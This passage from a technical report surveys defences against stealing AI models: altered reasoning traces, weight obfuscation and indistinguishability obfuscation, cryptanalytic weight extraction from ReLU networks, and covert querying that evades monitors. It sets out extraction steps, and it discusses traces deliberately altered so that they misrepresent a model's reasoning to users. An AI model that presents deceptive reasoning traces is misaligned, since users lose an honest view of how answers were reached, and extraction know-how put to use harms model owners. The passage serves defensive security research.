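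The defences also assume that the copier learns from one source. Ma and colleagues state this assumption, and Hartman and colleagues assume that the copier has no clean traces to add. But the US advisory describes companies that drew on four families of models at once, and any large laboratory has its own data. Altered traces would then be only part of the training material. It is unclear how much this would reduce the harm to the copier's model, because a small share of bad examples can matter if they are the only ones on a difficult topic.

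A copier can also ignore the trace and use only the final answer, which all these defences try to keep correct because users would not pay for it otherwise. A correct answer to a mathematics problem is enough to grade the student's own attempts, so it can be used for reinforcement learning without any reasoning attached, much as a copy of a classifier can be trained on labels alone. The copier loses the head start that traces provide, which was useful in the experiments by Javaheri and colleagues. Altering the trace also cannot stop a copier from using the model to grade the student's attempts. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against written criteria for reinforcement learning.

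### What the user is told

People read a model's reasoning trace to decide whether to trust its answer. On hard problems, the model also relies on the trace to reach that answer, since He and colleagues found that open reasoning models lost most of their accuracy when it was erased. So it matters whether an altered trace still accurately shows how the model reached its conclusion.

Under ADS and CALA, the visible text is what the model actually wrote on the way to its answer, but much of it is bad reasoning. In a blind check of 50 GSM8K traces from each method, at about the same teacher accuracy, 36 of the CALA traces and 31 of the ADS traces were strictly valid, a difference that could be chance. The CALA researchers use the term "anti-distillation hacking" for cases where the model gives the right answer after incoherent steps. A user who finds such steps in a calculation cannot tell that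 they are meant to hinder copying.

Deleting sentences changes a trace more subtly, because the model wrote everything that remains, but sentences that express doubt are removed first. Suppose a nurse asks for a dose, and the model writes in its trace that it is unclear whether the weight is in kilograms or pounds. TARS would remove that sentence before almost any other. Hartman and colleagues regard such remarks as redundant because they add no facts or calculations, but a careful reader often needs them most.

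Rewriting departs furthest from an honest account of how the teacher reached its answer. After the teacher has answered, another model writes the text under instructions to make it useless for learning. When that model also corrects a mistake by the teacher, the trace describes a calculation the teacher never made. A human student who learns from the trace could pick up the same bad habits as a model trained on it.

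Summaries also lose information, but a provider can label them as summaries. A provider who alters traces can't be as open about it, because telling users which steps to distrust would also tell anyone trying to copy the model. Ma and colleagues require that the changes not be easily detectable, and Hartman and colleagues include the same requirement in their definition of a good defence. Providing a summary, or no trace at all, is therefore more honest, even though it shows less.

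Ma and colleagues also tried hiding a watermark in a tenth of the traces. With only five test queries, they recognised a copy with 8 billion weights in every trial, with no false alarms. Hartman and colleagues mention a method that links the random choices behind answers to similar questions from different accounts. Each user sees normal text, but a copier who spreads questions over many accounts gets less varied answers. Refusing to answer questions on whole subjects can also work. Javaheri and colleagues cite a report that Claude Fable 5's refusal to answer cybersecurity queries foiled one attempt to distil its hacking skills, but researchers with legitimate questions are refused too.

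Javaheri and colleagues are most hopeful about detecting copiers by the pattern of their requests, since a single question about a proof looks the same whoever asks it. Providers seem to detect copying mainly after it has happened. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) lists distillation among the kinds of misuse the company disrupted up to August. In one case Anthropic described in February, a single reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copiers' requests with those of ordinary customers.

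## Has any of these defences been proved secure?

None of the defences described so far has been proved to stop a thief from building a good copy of the network, though a few have proofs of narrower claims. Cryptographers have a general method for hiding programs that they can prove secure under stated assumptions, but it is far too slow for a neural network. No way of hiding a program can protect the information its answers reveal, and for small networks a thief can recover every weight from the answers. For most of these defences, the evidence comes from tests, and many of those tests were too easy.

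### What a proof has to contain

A security proof defines what an attacker can see and do, and how much computing time they have. It also defines the attacker's goal, such as learning one weight or building a copy within two percentage points of the original model's accuracy. It then shows that any such attacker has only a tiny probability of reaching that goal.

Some proofs show that the thief doesn't have enough information to recover the weights. Suppose the owner stores each weight as a whole number from 0 to 255, adds a random number from the same range, and subtracts 256 if the total passes 255. A weight of 37 with a random 163 becomes 200, but so does a weight of 90 with a random 110. The stored 200 fits all 256 possible weights equally well, so even unlimited computing power doesn't help the thief. The proof holds only if the owner uses each random number once, because reuse exposes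 the differences between weights, as in one version of ConvShatter. It also covers only the file, so the thief can still run the network and train a copy on its answers.

Most proofs in modern cryptography are reductions. Here, a reduction would be a method for turning any example of a well-known hard problem into a scrambled network whose original weights contain the solution. A fast program for recovering the weights would then solve the hard problem quickly, so if the hard problem has no fast solution, the program can't exist. The argument for ArrowCloak lacked such a method. Amulet's security argument is that the attacker lacks the information he needs, although he can see the signs of some hidden numbers. MimosaNet's is based on the number of combinations an attacker would have to try, which limits only an attacker who tries them one by one.

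Zhou and colleagues, whose Collapse attack broke ArrowCloak and similar schemes, describe the attacker and his goal as a game. The attacker gets a fixed number of scrambled versions of the weights and a fixed amount of labelled data. He can use any method whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size (polynomial time). He wins if his copy's accuracy is at most δ below the owner's. If δ is too large, even a perfect scheme loses. For example, if the owner's model is 92 per cent accurate and queries alone give a copy that is 91 per cent accurate, every scheme loses when δ is 2 points.

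They also prove that, under certain conditions, combining two scrambling steps makes theft no easier than against either step alone. This guarantee helps little when each step is weak, and Collapse defeated a combination of four kinds of step.

Other proofs concern a goal that the thief doesn't need to achieve. *QUEEN*, a defence that alters a classifier's probabilities, comes with a lower bound on the error of any adaptive attack that tries to restore the original probabilities. But a thief can train a copy on the top label without restoring them.

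### The ideal of a black box

Cryptographers have studied the obfuscation of programs in general, and a neural network is a program. Barak, Goldreich and colleagues (2010), in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, the full version of a paper from 2001, define an obfuscator as a procedure O that turns a program C into a new program O(C). The new program must compute the same function, and its size may grow only polynomially. The third condition is the security one, which they call the "virtual black box" property. For every efficient attacker A who studies O(C) and answers some yes-or-no question about it, there must be an efficient simulator S who does as well with only the size of C and the ability to run it on chosen inputs:

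|Pr[A(O(C)) = yes] − Pr[S, with queries to C, = yes]| ≤ α(|C|).

Here |C| is the size of the program, and α shrinks faster than one divided by any polynomial. The definition formalizes the query-only baseline by requiring that holding the obfuscated code be no more useful than sending queries. If a network were obfuscated in this way, a thief who has the phone could do no more than a customer of an online service.

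Barak and colleagues proved that no obfuscator can achieve this for all programs. Their proof uses two small programs and two random secrets, a password α and a message β, each, for example, 128 bits long. The first program returns β if its input is α, and otherwise returns zeros. The second takes the code of another program as input, runs that code on α, and returns 1 if the result is β.

An attacker who has the code of both programs can run the second on the code of the first and get 1. If the owner replaces the first program with one that always returns zeros, the attacker gets 0. The attacker can therefore always tell the two cases apart, however thoroughly the owner has scrambled the code, because scrambled code still runs.

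Someone with only query access can't do this, because they have no code to give to the second program and would see only zeros unless they guessed the secrets. A trillion guesses at the password would have about a 3 in 10²⁷ chance of success. The obfuscated code is therefore more useful than queries, which contradicts the definition. Barak and colleagues combine the two programs into one by adding an input bit that selects between them.

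If a program can only read inputs of a fixed length, obfuscation may make the first program too long for the second to read. Barak and colleagues solve this problem with a more elaborate second program built from one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

In their full result, they construct programs whose entire source code anyone can reconstruct from any equivalent program, although queries reveal nothing about it. The theorem holds even if the obfuscator has unlimited time or makes occasional mistakes, so it also covers methods that change a network's answers slightly, as distillation does.

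If certain problems such as factoring are hard, the theorem also holds for circuits of fixed depth built from threshold gates. A threshold gate adds up weighted inputs and outputs 1 if the total t reaches a limit L. Two ReLU neurons can do the same with whole numbers, since

ReLU(t − L + 1) − ReLU(t − L)

is 1 when t is at least L and 0 otherwise. A network of fixed depth that reads only zeros and ones can therefore contain one of these programs, and no method of obfuscating neural networks can be a virtual black box for all of them.

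The theorem doesn't rule out obfuscating an ordinary image classifier. Barak and colleagues call their counterexample somewhat contrived, and they leave open whether some restricted class of useful programs can be obfuscated. But a proof for classifiers would have to use some property that classifiers have and the counterexample lacks. One such property is that queries reveal everything about the program. If someone can reconstruct a program exactly from its answers, the owner can publish that reconstruction as the obfuscated version. It meets the definition because it reveals nothing that queries wouldn't.

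### A weaker promise that can be kept

Barak and colleagues also proposed a weaker goal, indistinguishability obfuscation (iO). It requires that if two programs have the same size and give the same output for every input, no efficient observer can tell their obfuscated versions apart.

Indistinguishability obfuscation is easy if computing time is unlimited. *Exact Non-Identity Check and Gate-Teleportation-Based Indistinguishability Obfuscation are NP-hard* (2025) repeats a simple construction from the original work. The obfuscator lists every program of the given size in a fixed order and outputs the first one that computes the right function. Equivalent programs then give the same output, so it doesn't reveal which of them was the starting program. The list is far too long to search in practice. The survey chapter *Indistinguishability obfuscation* describes the aim as a pseudo-canonical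 form, meaning that the outputs for equivalent programs may differ, but no efficient observer can tell them apart.

iO would hide which exact rewriting of a network its owner started with, including the order of the neurons, the split neurons and any padding. Goldwasser and Rothblum (2007), in *On Best-Possible Obfuscation*, studied an obfuscator whose output reveals no more than any other program of similar size with the same function. According to *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures* (2026), which reviews the field, they showed that this is equivalent to iO when the obfuscator is efficient. So if any exact rewriting of a network could hide its weights, iO at a similar size would hide them too.

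Nobody can say how much the best rewriting hides, though, and for some networks it may hide nothing. The guarantee doesn't cover distilled imitations, because they aren't exactly equivalent to the original. It also doesn't stop a thief from using the obfuscated network or training another network on its answers.

### What iO assumes and what it costs

In 2021 Jain, Lin and Sahai built iO from problems that cryptographers already considered hard. Their 2022 construction needs three assumptions, listed in Suegami's slides *Talk about Diamond iO at the Obfuscation workshop* (2025). The first, learning parity with noise, is that a large set of linear equations is hard to solve when some of the answers are wrong. The construction uses a version with larger numbers instead of bits. The second concerns elliptic-curve groups with a pairing, an operation that lets anyone multiply two hidden numbers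 once. The third is that a very simple generator, in which each output bit depends on only a few input bits, can produce numbers that look random.

Other constructions use lattices, the basis of Learning with Errors, because quantum computers should not be able to break them, but these constructions need newer assumptions. Diamond iO, by Suegami, Bottazzi and Park (2025), relies on ordinary Learning with Errors and two stronger variants. One variant, evasive Learning with Errors, concerns matrices B and P and a hint K, a matrix of small numbers for which B × K = P. Anyone with a disguised version of S × B, where S is secret, can multiply it by K to get a disguised version of S × P. The assumption is roughly that K has no other use, so if the disguised versions of both products look random without K, the disguised S × B still looks random with it.

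Researchers have found attacks on some uses of this assumption, and Suegami's slides describe two ways to avoid them. The team devised the other variant, all-product Learning with Errors, and argues that a known attack on related schemes doesn't apply to it. The security proof depends on these assumptions, which few people have yet tried to break.

For now, obfuscation of this kind makes programs too large for it to be used on neural networks. In theory, an early line of constructions turned a formula with s gates into an obfuscated program of about s^10.92 units, later reduced to s⁵. For 1,000 gates, that is about 10³³ and then 10¹⁵ units, before constant factors. *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures* also describes newer schemes whose obfuscated programs grow almost in proportion to the original, but only when there is a short proof that the two programs being compared are equivalent.

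Suegami and colleagues write that iO "remains far from practical". By their own estimate, they made one step of the calculation at least 2¹¹⁸ times faster, and that step now takes less than 10⁻³¹ per cent of the estimated running time. Nearly all the remaining time is spent on decryption in another part of the scheme, which they did not remove.

Researchers have obfuscated only tiny programs so far. The podcast newsletter Zero Knowledge reports in *The First Steps Toward Practical iO?* that obfuscating a circuit with a 4-bit input can take over six hours and produce a 50-gigabyte file. Such a circuit has only 16 possible inputs, so its owner could publish all 16 answers instead. The code was also incomplete in 2025. Suegami's slides list its gaps, including that it hides only a key rather than the whole circuit and that its settings might be too optimistic to be secure.

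PSE, the Ethereum Foundation group behind the project, planned in its roadmap, *Machina iO*, to obfuscate programs with at least 64 input bits for the first time in the third quarter of 2026. An image for the digit reader has 784 pixels of eight bits each, or 6,272 bits, 98 times that minimum.

### The cryptographic results of late 2026

Several recent discoveries concern the kinds of mathematics that iO depends on. In November 2026 Anthropic shared a set of results about lattices with a group of cryptographers, who published CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). The main result is a quantum attack on some structured lattices, whose repeating pattern makes them faster to use. The attack's running time grows only slightly faster than a polynomial, but at the sizes now in use it takes far more computation than older attacks, and it needs a large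 quantum computer.

Anthropic found no better attack on unstructured lattices, with or without a quantum computer, and CIRG writes that other results in the set strengthen the case for these lattices. The proof for Diamond iO assumes that unstructured Learning with Errors is hard, and the attack doesn't affect that assumption. The attack would matter for a faster version of Diamond iO built on structured lattices. The new results don't show whether the two stronger variants are safe.

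The constructions that rely on elliptic curves are more exposed. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithm, but said that the weaknesses were unrelated to the lattice papers and did not affect the new post-quantum standards. Slashdot's *Anthropic, OpenAI Found Flaw In Weaker Version of Elliptic Curve Cryptography* (2026) summarises a New York Times report that the flaw affects one version of elliptic-curve cryptography and can be exploited without a quantum computer. It is unclear whether the flaw extends to the special curves used for pairings. If it does, one of the assumptions behind the constructions by Jain, Lin and Sahai would fail. Even if it doesn't, a large quantum computer would break those curves.

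### What queries alone can reveal

Even perfect obfuscation can't hide what a thief can learn by running the program. In a ReLU network, a thief may be able to learn every weight this way, because the output bends where each neuron switches on.

Suppose a network has two inputs and one hidden neuron, and its score is 5 × ReLU(3x₁ − x₂ + 1). If the thief holds x₂ at 0 and raises x₁, the score stays at 0 until x₁ reaches −⅓, then rises by 15 per unit. If he holds x₁ at 0 and lowers x₂, the score stays at 0 until x₂ falls to 1, then rises by 5 per unit. The slopes give the ratio of the incoming weights, 3 to −1. If he takes the weights to be 3 and −1, the bias b must be 1, because 3 × (−⅓) + b is 0 at the first bend. He doesn't need the true scale, since he can correct for it in the next layer. After recovering a layer, he removes it from his calculations and starts on the next one.

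The sign of each neuron is harder to find. For any total z,

5 × ReLU(z) = 5z + 5 × ReLU(−z).

A neuron with the weights (3, −1) and one with (−3, 1) make the same bend, and the remaining linear term, 5z, could come from other neurons. A layer of 100 neurons has 2¹⁰⁰ possible combinations of signs, about 10³⁰, so the thief needs a faster method than trying them all.

The table summarises the history of the attack given in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2026).

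| Published | What the attacker sees | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Scores | Carlini and colleagues treat weight recovery as code-breaking |
| 2024 | Scores | The work grows only polynomially with the size of the network |
| 2024 | Top label only | The first attack, but finding the signs takes exponential time |
| 2025 | Top label only | Polynomial time, though for trained networks the sign step was tested with access to the network's internals |
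| 2026 | Scores | A complete attack on trained networks |
| 2026 | Top label only | A complete attack on trained networks, by Ito and colleagues |

An attacker who sees only labels traces the boundary between two of them, such as "7" and "1", and looks for bends. Each bend gives him two directions of the boundary, one where a neuron is on and one where it is off. Ito and colleagues noticed that how closely the neuron's weights match the boundary's direction varies more from bend to bend when the neuron is on. Comparing the variation on the two sides reveals the neuron's sign without further queries. With 50 bends per neuron, they found 506 of 510 signs in a digit classifier with five hidden layers of 128 neurons. The earlier method needed between 100 and 1,000 bends.

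The complete attack worked on networks with four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons, trained on MNIST and on a similar collection of clothing images. The copies gave the same label as the originals on over 98 per cent of 100,000 random-noise inputs, so the paper's headline figure doesn't measure agreement on real digits. If the networks read all 784 pixels, they have about 14,000 weights and biases, compared with 79,510 in the digit reader.

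The attack requires that the attacker know the architecture and be able to send any input, and that the network consist of fully connected ReLU layers and calculate with high precision. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) describes the precision as typically 64 bits and concludes that the polynomial-time attacks don't work on its own larger convolutional networks, which use 16 bits. High precision matters because the attacker locates a bend by comparing answers at points very close together. If rounding makes those answers equal, or adds small steps of its own, he can't find the bend.

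Some neurons also make extraction harder at any precision. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) examines neurons that are on for practically every input and so never produce a bend. In networks trained on MNIST, switching some of them off would take a number of queries that grows exponentially with depth, and missing them causes errors in the deeper layers. The paper also gives an algorithm that handles such neurons.

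Researchers are removing the other conditions one at a time. *Delving into Cryptanalytic Extraction of PReLU Neural Networks* (2025) extends the attack to PReLU, a version of ReLU that passes on part of a negative total. It also finds that the attack takes almost the same effort however many of the top scores the service returns, so an owner gains nothing against this attack by showing the top three instead of all ten. *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (2026) deals with convolutional networks of unknown design and cites work from August 2026 on other activation functions.

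Disguising the file can't protect the weights of small, precise ReLU networks, because a thief can ignore the file and query the network. These attacks don't work on large 16-bit networks, but that doesn't prove that no attack can. According to *Beyond Scalar Probes* (2026), Charles Fefferman showed that, under suitable conditions, knowing a network's function exactly is enough to determine its weights. It is still unknown how many queries, and at what precision, a thief would need to recover them. Zhao and colleagues conclude in their survey that theory can't yet measure these limits.

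### Can a service catch the thief by his queries?

An online service could leave its answers alone and look for customers whose queries resemble theft. A theorem from 2023 limits this approach. It covers any efficient defence that judges customers by the distribution of their queries and lets honest ones use the model freely. If learning parity with noise is hard enough, no such defence can reliably stop theft of every model that a decision tree of moderate size can compute. (A decision tree reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no questions.)

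The proof uses an attack called covert learning. The thief builds each query around a hidden pattern that helps him decode the answer. To anyone who doesn't know the pattern, the queries look like those of an honest customer. A monitor that could tell them apart could also solve the noisy equations, so the thief goes undetected under the same assumption that makes codes based on these equations secure, which is that they are too hard to solve.

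The theorem doesn't cover detection that uses the evidence Anthropic reported against its copiers, such as payment records, shared addresses and thousands of accounts opened at once. It is also about decision trees rather than the neural networks people steal. But a large enough network can compute any such tree, so no monitor that looks only at queries can be proved to protect all networks.

### Testing when there is no proof

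Without a proof, an owner has to rely on the failure of past attacks, which doesn't rule out a stronger one. Zhou and colleagues complain that designers of weight scrambling try "a handful of obvious inversions" and then declare their scheme secure. The designers knew those attacks while they worked and would have changed any design that the attacks broke, so the attacks can be expected to fail in the final test. The useful test is an attack by someone who knows everything about the finished method except its keys and has time to work on it.

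Attackers sometimes need to adapt very little to weaken a defence. Libon and colleagues weakened antidistillation sampling just by deleting the repeated passages from the model's text before training on it.

A test also needs two comparisons. One is with the query-only baseline, and the other is with the network a thief could train from public models and his own data without touching the owner's. He will use whichever is better, so call the higher of the two B. If U is the accuracy of a copy made from the undefended model, and D the accuracy of a copy made from the defended one, the share of the theft's value that the defence removes is

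(U − the higher of D and B) / (U − B).

A copy that scores below B counts as B. The table applies this to four results from earlier sections.

| Defence | Undefended copy (U) | Without stealing the weights or answers (B) | Copy in a simple test | Copy by an adapted attacker | Value removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArrowCloak | 91.11% | 62.51% | 40.97% | 90.33% | 100%, then 3% |
| Nasty teacher, CIFAR-100 | 74.24% | 71.17% | 64.49% | 74.04% | 100%, then 7% |
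| DeepObfuscation, ResNet-18 fine-tuned on STL10 | 78.86% | 58.67% | 75.97% | Not tested | 14% |
| Replacement for ArrowCloak by Zhou and colleagues | 91.11% | 62.51% | 62.23% | Not tested | 100% |

B is the query-only baseline in the first and last rows, and in the others it is what the thief gets by training on his own labelled images. By this measure, the nasty teacher's apparent effect of almost ten points shrinks to three, and a higher temperature removes nearly all of that. The remaining 0.2 points could be due to chance, because the figures in the nasty teacher's row come from two papers.

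The DeepObfuscation figure is probably too generous, because B comes from a network trained from random weights. A real thief would start from a public pretrained network, which would raise B and reduce what he gains by stealing. The 100 per cent in the last row is provisional, because it comes from an attack designed for the older schemes.

A fair test gives the attacker the same data and the same number of queries in every condition compared. Otherwise a defence can look strong because the researchers gave the attacker too little data or too few queries, or because they gave the baseline more help than the attack. Tests of query-based copying should also include attackers whose images resemble the owner's, since defences that rely on detecting unusual queries do much worse against them.

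Independent testing helps. In other researchers' tests, MergeGuard reduced the accuracy of the owner's model more than its designers had reported, and MAD harmed the copy less. Such disagreements are hard to resolve because the field has no common test. *Model Privacy* (2025) identifies the same problem for both attacks and defences, and proposes a shared way to score them by how much accuracy the owner gives up for a given loss to the thief.
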